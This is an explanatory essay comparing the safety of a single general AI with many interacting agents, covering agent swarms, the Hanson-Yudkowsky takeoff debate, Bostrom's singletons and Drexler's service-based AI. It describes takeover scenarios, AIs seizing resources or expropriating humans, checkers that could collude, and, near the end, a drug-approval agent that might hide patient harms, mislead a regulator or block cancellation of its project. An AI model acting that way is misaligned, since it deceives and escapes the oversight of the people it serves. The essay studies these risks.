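# Is general AI safer as one system or as many interacting agents?

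## Three ways in which AI can be distributed

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people do. It might be a single system, or it might be many specialized AI programs that divide work among themselves. Researchers disagree about which form would carry less risk of catastrophe. Some expect many specialized systems to be easier to check and contain. Others expect interactions among many systems to cause failures that one system alone would never cause. Still others think the number of systems matters little compared with other factors, such as whether anyone can reliably shape an AI's goals.

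Part of the trouble is that people use "distributed" to describe an AI with many parts, AI with many owners, and AI of many different makes. AI can have one of these properties without the others.

### Agents and the division of work

These programs are mostly language-model agents. A language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that continues the text it is given. By itself it can only write. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until it writes that the task is done.

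*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria for its survey of 30 prominent agent products. It includes only products that can do most of a task without constant user input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls without help), change things outside the chat window, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

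An agent can also use other agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a research product in which a lead agent reads the user's question, drafts a plan and saves it to memory. The model can hold only 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so it might otherwise lose the plan partway through. The lead agent then starts several subagents and gives each an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to do more research, and a last agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. The results depend a good deal on the lead agent's instructions. When early lead agents told subagents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's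 work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic's engineers chose that chain of command, but newer teams need less of it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown explained in September 2026 that OpenAI, where he is a researcher, now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a product feature in which named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check the result. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* acknowledges that agents have learned to organise such teams themselves, although not long ago it seemed that people would have to design them as carefully as they design a company.

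### What counts as general AI, and as a catastrophe

Definitions of general AI differ over how much a system must be able to do and how well. For Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, it must be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because human cognition is specialised, so matching it would not make a system general, and because a focus on cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as walking. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it has little bearing on risk, since an AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work could do enormous harm whatever we called it.

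*Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in levels. A level-four agent can operate in the majority of human cognitive domains, and a level-five agent can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. "Nearly all" falls between the two. By some definitions, existing models are close to general AI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* sets the standard at matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there, with large gaps remaining in some areas.

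Most of these definitions describe one AI, but a group can also meet them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a group of agents whose complementary skills add up to general capability, though none of them is general alone. In the paper's example, agent A takes a request for a financial report and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. If groups like this covered enough kinds of work, general AI would exist without anyone having built a general system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of networks, with general capability belonging to the pattern of interaction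 between the nodes rather than to any single node.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that patchwork AGI does not require a central organiser, because agents could find one another and buy or borrow skills directly. Some members could be people doing narrow jobs, including physical ones, and the group would still qualify in a weaker sense as long as the agents set the objectives. General AI could be harder to detect in a network than in a single model that a laboratory can test, because there may be no clear moment when the network becomes general. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any single member, across a wide enough range of domains. They treat modular systems that a developer assembles on purpose as a separate case, because the developer could build in safeguards from the start. Eric Drexler's earlier model of general AI as a growing set of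 bounded services is a related idea.

"Catastrophe" also needs a minimum threshold, and California has set one in law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, concerns the most capable models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes the qualifying incidents as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime that an AI commits autonomously, and loss of control over an AI. Much of the safety literature is about events far above this threshold, up to human extinction.

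### Structure, control and origin

An AI system is distributed in structure if its general capability exists only in the combined work of many agents or services. A system in which one AI has that capability by itself is monolithic.

Control concerns who can direct, change or stop the AI. It is separate from structure, since one company can own ten thousand agents and ten thousand people can each own a complete general system. Combining structure and control gives four cases.

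| | One owner has control | Many independent owners have control |
|---|---|---|
| **One system holds the capability** | One project builds a single general model and runs it on its own servers | Thousands of users each run their own copy of one open-weight model |
| **Many parts supply the capability** | One laboratory runs a swarm, such as the 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on a mathematical problem in 2026 | Agents with different owners trade services in an open market, as Tomašev and colleagues propose |

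Most safety research has been based on the case of a single model under one project. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the standard methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers or reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble, rest on the assumption that there is one AI and one developer who can test and correct it.

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and each person who does has the entire system. The copies need not communicate with each other, and no one can recall them. Control is therefore widely distributed even though the system's structure is not distributed at all. Treating "distributed" as one property leaves no way to describe this case.

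In a laboratory swarm, one owner runs many agents and can in principle switch them all off. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The open market is only beginning to exist. Personal agents from Meta, OpenAI and other firms now act for separate users. In an example from One Useful Thing, one of them asked an airline to extend its user's expiring credit. But agents still work mostly with tools and websites rather than with each other. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues studied, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, while only six, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent, a standard for connecting agents to other agents.

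In real products, the distinction between one owner and many is also unclear, because different parties control different layers. HubSpot, a maker of business software, lets its customers build agents from templates. The customer decides what the agent does and when it needs approval, HubSpot runs the platform, and OpenAI supplies the only models the platform supports. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls, or can see, what the other contributes. Whether having many product owners also means that many parties hold power is a separate and harder question.

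The third way AI can be distributed is by origin. Agents share an origin if they are copies of one model, or if their developers built them from similar data with similar methods. The degree of shared origin varies within every cell of the table.

The agents in a swarm can all run the same model or run different ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were "mostly clones", according to Understanding AI. Anthropic's research product has used two of the company's own models, with a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 and subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. A company could also mix models from different providers, since nine of the 30 products in the index let the customer choose among models from several.

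In the open market, products with different owners are often built on related models. Nearly all 30 products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so two firms that compete for the same customers may be selling the same model through different interfaces. The exceptions are mainly Chinese developers, who run their own models.

Users of an open-weight model start with identical copies, but some retrain theirs on their own data, so the copies come to differ despite their common origin. Even a project with a single general model can choose whether to check its work with a second copy or with a model of different origin, which is less likely to miss the same errors.

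Engineers also speak of distributed training, in which many chips, sometimes in several data centres, train one model together. Spreading the training across sites doesn't change the model's structure, so the result can still be a single monolithic model with one owner.

### Where one system ends and many begin

The two rows of the table are less distinct than they look. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted that developers might copy one AI and have the copies act in the world in parallel. OpenAI's 10,000 agents are an example, and it is not obvious that they form a distributed system in the strict sense. If one instance could have solved the problem alone given enough time, then the capability came from the model, and using many agents only saved time. Brown seems to think this is what happened. He told an interviewer that the main cause was a very powerful model, and that he would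 give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit. OpenAI has not tested how many agents the problem needed, because the experiment would cost too much.

However, in a September 2026 paper described by Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley compared teams of agents with single agents that had ample time and resources. The teams still scored higher on some benchmarks, and on one task only the team ever reached the end. This looks like a capability of the group, but the evidence rests on a few examples, and no one yet knows how far it generalises.

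A network of agents can also behave like one agent, which blurs the distinction between one system and many. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations, which can have and act on aims that differ from those of any employee. How much a group behaves this way may vary with the model. In small video game trials covered by Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, researchers set teams of GPT agents against teams of Claude agents. They concluded that the GPT agents acted more like a hive, whereas the Claude agents had one leader and made decisions in a roughly democratic way. The GPT teams won six of seven matches in one game. Seven matches are too few to show much about which arrangement works better, but a team that behaves like a hive is a poor example of many independent agents, however many processes are running.

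So counting agents tells us very little. It is more useful to ask whether any one part could do the whole job, and whether the parts pursue one goal or several. The answers can change with the system's surroundings, because even a monolithic general AI would probably work in an economy full of lesser agents and human institutions, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* observes.

### Comparing like with like

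Comparing the safety of a single system with that of many interacting agents is meaningful only if the two are equally capable. Otherwise, the weaker one will look safer simply because it can do less.

It is hard to compare a single agent with a team at equal capability. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team with an Opus 4 lead and Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance on a separate test of web browsing. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from using more tokens.

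The time allowed also matters. Understanding AI reports a test by Anthropic in which 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Economists usually model this kind of diminishing return by assuming that n workers go n^λ times as fast as one, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for tasks that divide more easily. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of one recent OpenAI model. At those values, 100 agents would finish a job about 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent and use about 4 to 10 times as much computing in total. A comparison at equal capability therefore has to match speed as well as the range of tasks and the quality of the work. If a team can finish a task that no member could finish alone, however long it had, the team should be compared with a single system built on a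 stronger model.

Comparisons between one system and many should also hold control constant. One firm's monolithic system should be compared with one firm's swarm, and a world of privately held general systems with an open market of agents. Arguments often compare cases that differ in both the number of systems and who controls them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions among agents without having to decipher a single system's internal workings. But their proposed market also has a central registry of identities and emergency powers to halt trading. Some of its safety comes from having many parts, and some from having an authority that can halt activity, which a single system could also have. Origin should be held constant too, because a swarm of identical agents and a group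 of different models may differ in risk even when one firm runs both.

Finally, the chance of a failure should be kept separate from its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a single general system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms 1,000 people, and that a hundred agents with the same combined capability each have a 1% chance of a failure that harms 10. The expected harm is 10 people a year in both cases (0.01 × 1,000 for the single system and 100 × 0.01 × 10 for the agents). If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, against 1% for the single system. The agents are therefore far worse when judged by the number of accidents. But California's measure of catastrophe is based on injuries to more than 50 people in a single incident, so the single system's failure would count as a catastrophe and no single agent's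 failure would.

All of this depends on the hundred agents failing independently. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together, there is again a 1% chance of harm to 1,000 people. If one agent's error can trigger errors in others, the size of a failure no longer depends much on the size of the part where it began.

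## The early debate over one AI or an economy of AIs

For a long time, people debating whether general AI would be one system or many were mostly trying to predict which would arrive, and they based their safety advice on their forecasts. Those who expected one AI to overtake everyone else thought the urgent task was to give it good values. Others expected thousands of AIs to develop together in an economy, and thought it made more sense to maintain the laws and markets those AIs would share with people.

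### Software that trades

The idea of an economy of AIs goes back at least to 1988, when Mark Miller, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, at MIT, published a set of papers on "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. An operating system shares out processor time and memory by fixed rules, which can't make use of what thousands of programmers each know about which jobs matter most. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed that programs should buy and sell these resources instead.

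In their sketch, every piece of hardware has an owner that charges programs for using it. Those programs pass the cost on to the programs they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, and the person at the end of the chain pays the whole bill. A program can be useful to the system without understanding it, as long as it sells its service for more than its inputs cost, because the prices of those inputs reflect how much everyone else wants them.

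A market like this needs something like property rights. Programmers already had a version of them called encapsulation, which stops one program from reading or altering another's internals, and Miller and Drexler wanted to extend it to computing resources. Well-designed software can make theft impossible, whereas a court can only punish it afterwards. Because negotiating uses resources, Miller and Drexler also wanted to limit trade, and expected small programs to band together into "firms" that run on orders internally and trade only with other firms.

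*Markets and Computation* also claims that such a market would itself be intelligent. The paper measures a system's intelligence by the range of goals the system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By that measure, human society is arguably the most intelligent system we know of, since no individual could match even the computer industry. Yet the members of a society want different things, and the society as a whole typically has no goals. A large market of programs would be similar, which makes it close to the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues described nearly forty years later.

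An intelligent market with no goals of its own can still do harm through what its members want, though it may seem safer because much of the fear of general AI is about a machine that wants something and is clever enough to get it. Miller and Drexler weren't writing about catastrophe. The closest risk they discussed was theft, and they thought software spread over many machines and owners would be harder to steal, much as a railroad is harder to steal than a car. In *Comparative Ecology*, also from 1988, they were looking for ways to evolve systems more competent than anyone could design directly, not proposing a way to make AI safe.

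### One project that outruns the world

The fullest debate over the opposite forecast took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky credited the basic idea to I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind able to make itself smarter would set off an "intelligence explosion".

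Yudkowsky starts with what has limited progress so far. The animals that natural selection designs don't change how it works, with rare exceptions such as the invention of sex. People invented writing and science with much the same brains that the first farmers had. In both cases, whatever makes the improvements stays nearly fixed, and Yudkowsky calls it a protected level. Progress has still sped up, because one discovery opens the way to others.

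An AI that fully understood its own source code would have no protected level. It could improve itself and then use the improved version to find the next improvement. A weak AI would get nowhere this way, just as a chimpanzee couldn't rewrite its own brain. But above some level of ability, each gain would help produce the next. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that thought millions of times faster than people would have to keep to the economy's pace or cooperate with a society of equals.

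The obvious objection is that each further step in intelligence may take far more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection pushed on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and that the later steps towards human intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. This evidence is thin because it comes from one lineage, and evolution's blind search may have run into quite different obstacles from the ones an engineer would meet. Yudkowsky himself said such analogies were good, at best, for qualitative predictions.

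Fast self-improvement also doesn't guarantee a single winner. Yudkowsky compared an AI takeover to the first molecule that copied itself, which was tiny but became the ancestor of every living thing because no other process on Earth was searching for improvements. That molecule had no rivals to trade with or learn from, whereas an AI project would have many. To explain why those rivals couldn't keep up, he suggested that competitors with very different designs would differ more in performance, and that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs off them.

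### Why Hanson expected many winners

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could make such a plan believable, and why anyone who found it unbelievable should believe a similar plan from an AI project.

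He thought something like the experiment had already happened. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he went on to lead a team that used its own tools to make better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing anyone.

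Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved them. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. If so, each project and its competitors get most of their ideas from outside.

Engelbart's failure is a good warning against mistaking a clever plan for a takeover. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools helped people whose brains stayed the same. It doesn't show what happens once the tool also does the research. Yudkowsky argued in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's loop of self-improvement was never tight enough.

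Hanson argued more generally that one competitor pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next win easier. He expected a smaller gap when firms need inputs from each other, when information leaks, when everyone uses common standards, or when firms own large shares in one another. He thought that leaks had grown over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, while farming and industry later spread with far less inequality between the leaders and the rest. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give more than 10%.

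Hanson expected a gradual build-up, but one that could lead to very fast growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later recap, says he expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. He also extrapolated from the growth spurts that came with humans, farming and industry to a future economy that might double every month. Yudkowsky complained that this was far too slow for a self-improving AI and far too fast for something like a series of intelligence-enhancing drugs. Both men thought growth could become extremely rapid, but they disagreed about how many would share in it.

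Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes near the protected level matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look about the same size. Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming, and he credited industry to networks of specialists more than to scientific thinking. He added that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't mean you know how to do it well. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that he hadn't even thought of farming as a major innovation. I don't think either side won, because three jumps in growth are weak evidence for a law of history, and so is one episode of brain evolution.

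### When a lead keeps growing

A toy model shows when a leading project would pull further ahead. Suppose a project's capability, C, grows at the rate dC/dt = kC^p, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly capability feeds its own growth. If p is 1, the leader and a follower double their capability in the same time, so the ratio between them stays constant. If p is above 1, the leader doubles faster and the ratio grows. If p is below 1, the follower doubles faster and the ratio shrinks. Yudkowsky in effect expected self-improvement to push p above 1.

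The sharing Hanson described is a separate factor. If rivals can copy every advance after, say, four months, they are never more than four months behind, however large p is. But the same delay can mean very different gaps in capability. If capability doubles once a year, a project four months behind has about 79% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that project has one-sixteenth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in front, while one lasting years or decades would probably leave several in competition.

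Yudkowsky returned to the problem in section 3.9 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that covers local and distributed explosions. He asked why the leading nation isn't vastly ahead of the runner-up if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. Part of the answer is surely that ideas cross borders in books, goods and people. Humans and chimpanzees had no such exchange, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Whether an intelligence explosion would be local therefore depends a great deal on whether AI projects are more like nations or more like species. Two laboratories that publish papers and hire each other's staff are like nations, while two AIs that rewrite themselves in private, each in a form the other can't use, might be more like species.

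### Good values or good institutions

Based on his list of factors, Hanson advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate the rest to promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors, such as shared standards and cross-ownership. Yudkowsky disagreed that dominance was the danger. He argued that whether an AI is "Friendly" depends on its ultimate values and what it ends up doing, so a single mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about.

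These views can lead to opposite policies. Sharing research between laboratories keeps any one of them from getting far ahead, which is what Hanson wanted. But it also lets more people build a dangerous AI, which is a serious problem if one AI with the wrong values is enough to cause a disaster. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky showed that the world he expected would be safer at equal capability. Yudkowsky had already argued, in a 2004 mailing-list post, that the number of AIs matters little.

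The market tradition did eventually produce a safety argument of its own. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests fairly well, because people and institutions with different aims trade voluntarily and hold each other in check. It proposes to bring AIs into that arrangement instead of building one AI to run the world. The model is the US Constitution, whose authors cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding ideal rulers. (Drexler developed a different alternative to a single agent, built on bounded services, in a 2019 report.)

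Foresight Institute adds that a race towards a single dominant AI is dangerous before anyone wins it. A nuclear power that expects a rival to take over the world soon has a reason to strike first, even if the AI it fears is impossible to build. This is a serious drawback of aiming for a single AI, although a world of many projects could provoke the same fear whenever one of them seemed about to pull far ahead. The proposal also depends on AIs being good trading partners. Human cooperation relies partly on shame and on our limited ability to fake our motives, and Foresight Institute concedes that AIs may lack both shame and this limit.

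### Bostrom's singletons and multipolar worlds

Bostrom gave the debate much of its later vocabulary. In 2006 he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be, for example, an AI or a world government, democratic or not. It could end arms races and other problems caused by rivalry. But if it had bad aims, there would be no outside power to correct it.

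The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers with advanced AI coexist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was not very hopeful about this either. Owners could copy digital workers cheaply, so wages might fall towards the cost of running a copy. People with capital might still live well from it, but people who relied on wages could struggle. He also thought a multipolar world might not last, since one power could pull ahead later or the powers could agree to unite.

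His third term, collective superintelligence, means a system of many lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind across many general fields. The term describes a system's structure, whereas "singleton" describes who has control. A swarm of agents that answered to one owner and dominated the world would be both a collective superintelligence and a singleton. This case was easy to miss because Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly argued about one powerful project against many separate ones.

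### A slow, shared rise could still end badly

Hanson thought that if AI improved across thousands of organisations that trade and copy, as he expected, people could thrive by owning a lot of resources, as long as property rights held. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a short post written in reply, argues that they would not. It points to nomads, who lost their land to farmers by force, and to the enclosure of common land in England. It argues that people take things when the gains from doing so become large enough, and that keeping biological humans alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources.

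Hanson answered that AIs would respect human property out of self-interest, since AIs that robbed people might next rob each other. The post replies that AIs would have less to gain from robbing each other, because an inefficient AI can simply adopt a better one's improvements and humans can't. AIs could therefore treat humans as a special case. The post concludes that AIs' values will decide the outcome, whether one project races ahead or all advance together.

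Two historical analogies don't prove much. Owners with little power have sometimes kept their property for centuries, and AIs might find a general rule against theft easier to maintain than one with an exception for humans. But enclosure is an awkward example for anyone who relies on law, because Parliament authorised much of it, which shows that a legal system can keep working smoothly while the people it once protected lose what they had.

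### The forecasts in 2026

Hanson's forecast has done better so far on whether one project would pull far ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, becoming the first of 17 models to hold the lead in turn through June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

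The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times, but several of those changes were between models from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and together the two models kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. Some of the changes are also too small to be statistically reliable. Even allowing for this, no company has pulled away from the others.

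Trailing models are also close to the leading ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, though the gap has been as wide as 14 months. These lags are roughly what the leaks and shared methods Hanson described would produce.

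Epoch's data isn't a decisive test of Yudkowsky's forecast. Epoch dates a lead from a model's release, so its data would miss an advance that a company used only in-house, as UberTool planned to do. More importantly, Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that could redesign itself from top to bottom. Short leads among models that companies have trained and released are weak evidence of what would happen once such an AI existed.

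Hanson was less accurate about how AI would arrive. In 2008 he guessed that emulations, or working computer copies of human brains, would come first, in about two to six decades. He agreed with most older AI researchers that directly programmed AI was many decades away. Language models fit neither description, since people don't copy them from brains or write their knowledge in by hand. They became useful for a wide range of intellectual work within two decades of his guess.

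In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and resources spent now had other uses. GPT-4 came out three and a half years later. He was right about short leads, but he could still be wrong about how long there was to prepare.

Hanson also seems to have expected that general ability would require many separate tools. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky took its simple design as evidence for his side, while Hanson doubted that success at one game showed much about how complex general AI must be. Since then, a few general models have taken over tasks that might have gone to thousands of specialised programs. There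 are many sellers, as Hanson expected, but nearly all the agent products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on the same few families of models.

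## The case that many task-focused systems are safer than one agent

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about which kind of AI would arrive. Eric Drexler, who had worked on software markets with Mark Miller in the 1980s, asked what people should build once they could build almost anything. He concluded that general AI could be many systems with limited jobs that do the work together, rather than a single system with goals of its own. People could then have the benefits without building the kind of machine that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared.

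### Two paths from one technology

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) assumes deliberately bad conditions. AI systems can already build better AI systems, and no one understands how they work inside. Commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and no one knows how to control a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any person. A table in the report compares two paths from there, roughly as follows:

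| | Path to an unsafe agent | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvement** | Open-ended, with no one guiding it | Measured, in steps that developers can repeat |
| **Product** | One superintelligent system | Superintelligent learners that know almost nothing |
| **Knowledge** | Broad knowledge of the world | Specialised lessons for each system |
| **Aims** | Explicit long-range goals | Solutions to problems that people set |
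| **Activity** | Plans for action on a global scale | Computation with assigned resources |
| **Result** | The system carries out its plans | The system delivers an answer and the task ends |

Both paths start with AI that improves AI. The danger comes from what the system on the left acquires afterwards, and Drexler proposes to stop it from acquiring those things.

His main tool is "distillation". In the report's notation, Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) means that the base AI rewrites the object AI to do better on some metric. If the metric is skill, the result is a smarter AI. The metric can also be small size, measured by minimum description length (MDL), with the requirement that the new AI still pass a broad range of tests after suitable lessons. The result is then the most compact general learner the base AI can make.

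A compact learner leaves out whatever it can be taught later. This includes vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and has to be learned, since even a very clever system could not guess the words of Chinese without seeing any. Plans for acting in the world should also be absent, because a specific plan needs facts about particular people, places and machines.

An AI might hide a plan inside parts it needs to pass its tests. Drexler answers that a capable distiller would replace needlessly complicated parts with new, simple ones, and wouldn't have to understand what it discards. But this works only if the distiller is not trying to deceive anyone. Drexler therefore assumes that the ability to improve AI comes before dangerous agency, or that developers can return to an early, harmless copy and redo the work.

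Developers would then teach each copy of the learner one specialty. They could shrink each specialist again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from the same saved state for every task so it never accumulates knowledge. Drexler sketches an engineering system built this way. One program discusses a design with the user, and another turns the discussion into a physical specification. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and catalogue the good ones. The program that talks to people does no engineering, and the engineering programs receive only physical descriptions.

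Drexler acknowledges that none of this guarantees safety. Safe specialists could combine into a system with effectively unlimited abilities, and no sharp line separates designing a circuit from planning a strategy. He claims only that these methods could widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

### General AI as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a broader claim that does not assume an emergency. Drexler calls the new model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a page or designing an aircraft part. Drexler treats general intelligence, in a person or a machine, as the ability to develop new abilities when they are needed. Developing new abilities can also be a service. Some systems would interpret a customer's request and propose a design, and others would train,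 test and monitor the product.

A comprehensive set of services can, by definition, do whatever a single general AI can do, so CAIS is one of the few proposals in the debate that compares the two forms at equal capability. A critic can still argue that no one could build such a set, or that it would be dangerous, but not that it is safer only because it does less.

The safety argument begins with the small size of each task. Bostrom had argued that almost any long-range goal gives an AI reasons to avoid being switched off, gather resources and improve itself. Drexler accepts this, but most AI services don't have long-range goals. A translation system, for example, may have a second to translate a paragraph, and seizing a power grid would not help it do that. Bostrom had also argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. Drexler replies that, if so, a highly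 intelligent system can have a goal limited to a small task.

Making a task-focused system better at its task should also make it more specialised. For example, if developers score a translation system on cost as well as quality, they penalise any computation that isn't about translation. According to Drexler, a well-optimised component has no spare computation for planning world domination.

Giving a system a narrow task makes it safer only if the task itself is harmless. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. Better training makes a system like that better at holding people's attention.

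Developers can also separate learning from acting. An AI can be capable without learning as it works, just as we would still call an engineer brilliant if a drug stopped her from forming new long-term memories. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the experience of many vehicles, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out. Each released version can stay fixed, so the tests it passed before release remain relevant. An agent that rewrites itself in use could soon be quite different from the agent that passed.

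Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting agent mainly because he thought it could improve faster than anything else. Drexler thinks fast progress doesn't require one. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training methods, benchmarks and chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI systems could take over these jobs one at a time, each building something other than itself, until AI technology was improving very quickly. An AI would also have to be good at AI development before it could improve itself enough to take over the world. Developers could use that skill in an open research process before the more dangerous skills appeared.

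Drexler would let people step back from basic research, where speed matters and the products don't directly affect the world, and keep them closely involved in applications. This division is sensible, but applications use the products of basic research, so a flaw in a common training method could end up in every service that developers build with it.

### What an inspector can know about a closed box

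Drexler assumes that the inner workings of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will stay opaque, so he argues for "functional transparency" instead. An inspector can know roughly what information a system has and what it can do, even without being able to read its internal code.

The simplest control is to withhold information. A system that has never received a fact, in training or in use, can't reveal or act on it unless it can infer the fact from something else. Inference has limits. For example, no one could work out the contents of an encyclopedia article from physics lessons that contained no language. These limits also apply to a chain of components, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, even in a code people can't read.

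Developers can also choose which system has an ability. If they train a design system with access to an efficient physics simulator, it has little need to develop its own. Each use of the simulator is then a request that an inspector can log. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. Requests for help with cooking and delivery would be normal, but a request for help making a nerve poison that could be added to food would be a warning, even if no one knew why the system had made it.

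Separate systems can also check one another. One can criticise another's proposal, and a third can attack the finished product to find weaknesses. Drexler thinks people could keep such checkers from colluding, provided they are diverse enough. If a single agent designs, tests and approves its own work, people have fewer places to add an outside check.

### One drug, two ways to make it

Drexler applies the argument to medicine, using an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares. An AI told to cure cancer without harming the patient might follow its instructions and still steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments.

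Suppose a company gives one agent a smaller goal: to win approval for a new cancer drug. The agent has a budget, access to a laboratory and an internet connection. It chooses a protein to target, designs a molecule, arranges the trials, analyses the results and writes to the regulator. Every step serves that goal. If the trial shows liver damage in a few patients, the agent could improve its chances of approval by leaving them out of the analysis, misleading a sceptical reviewer or stopping the company from cancelling the project. To rule all this out, the developers would have to build a great deal of human ethics into one goal.

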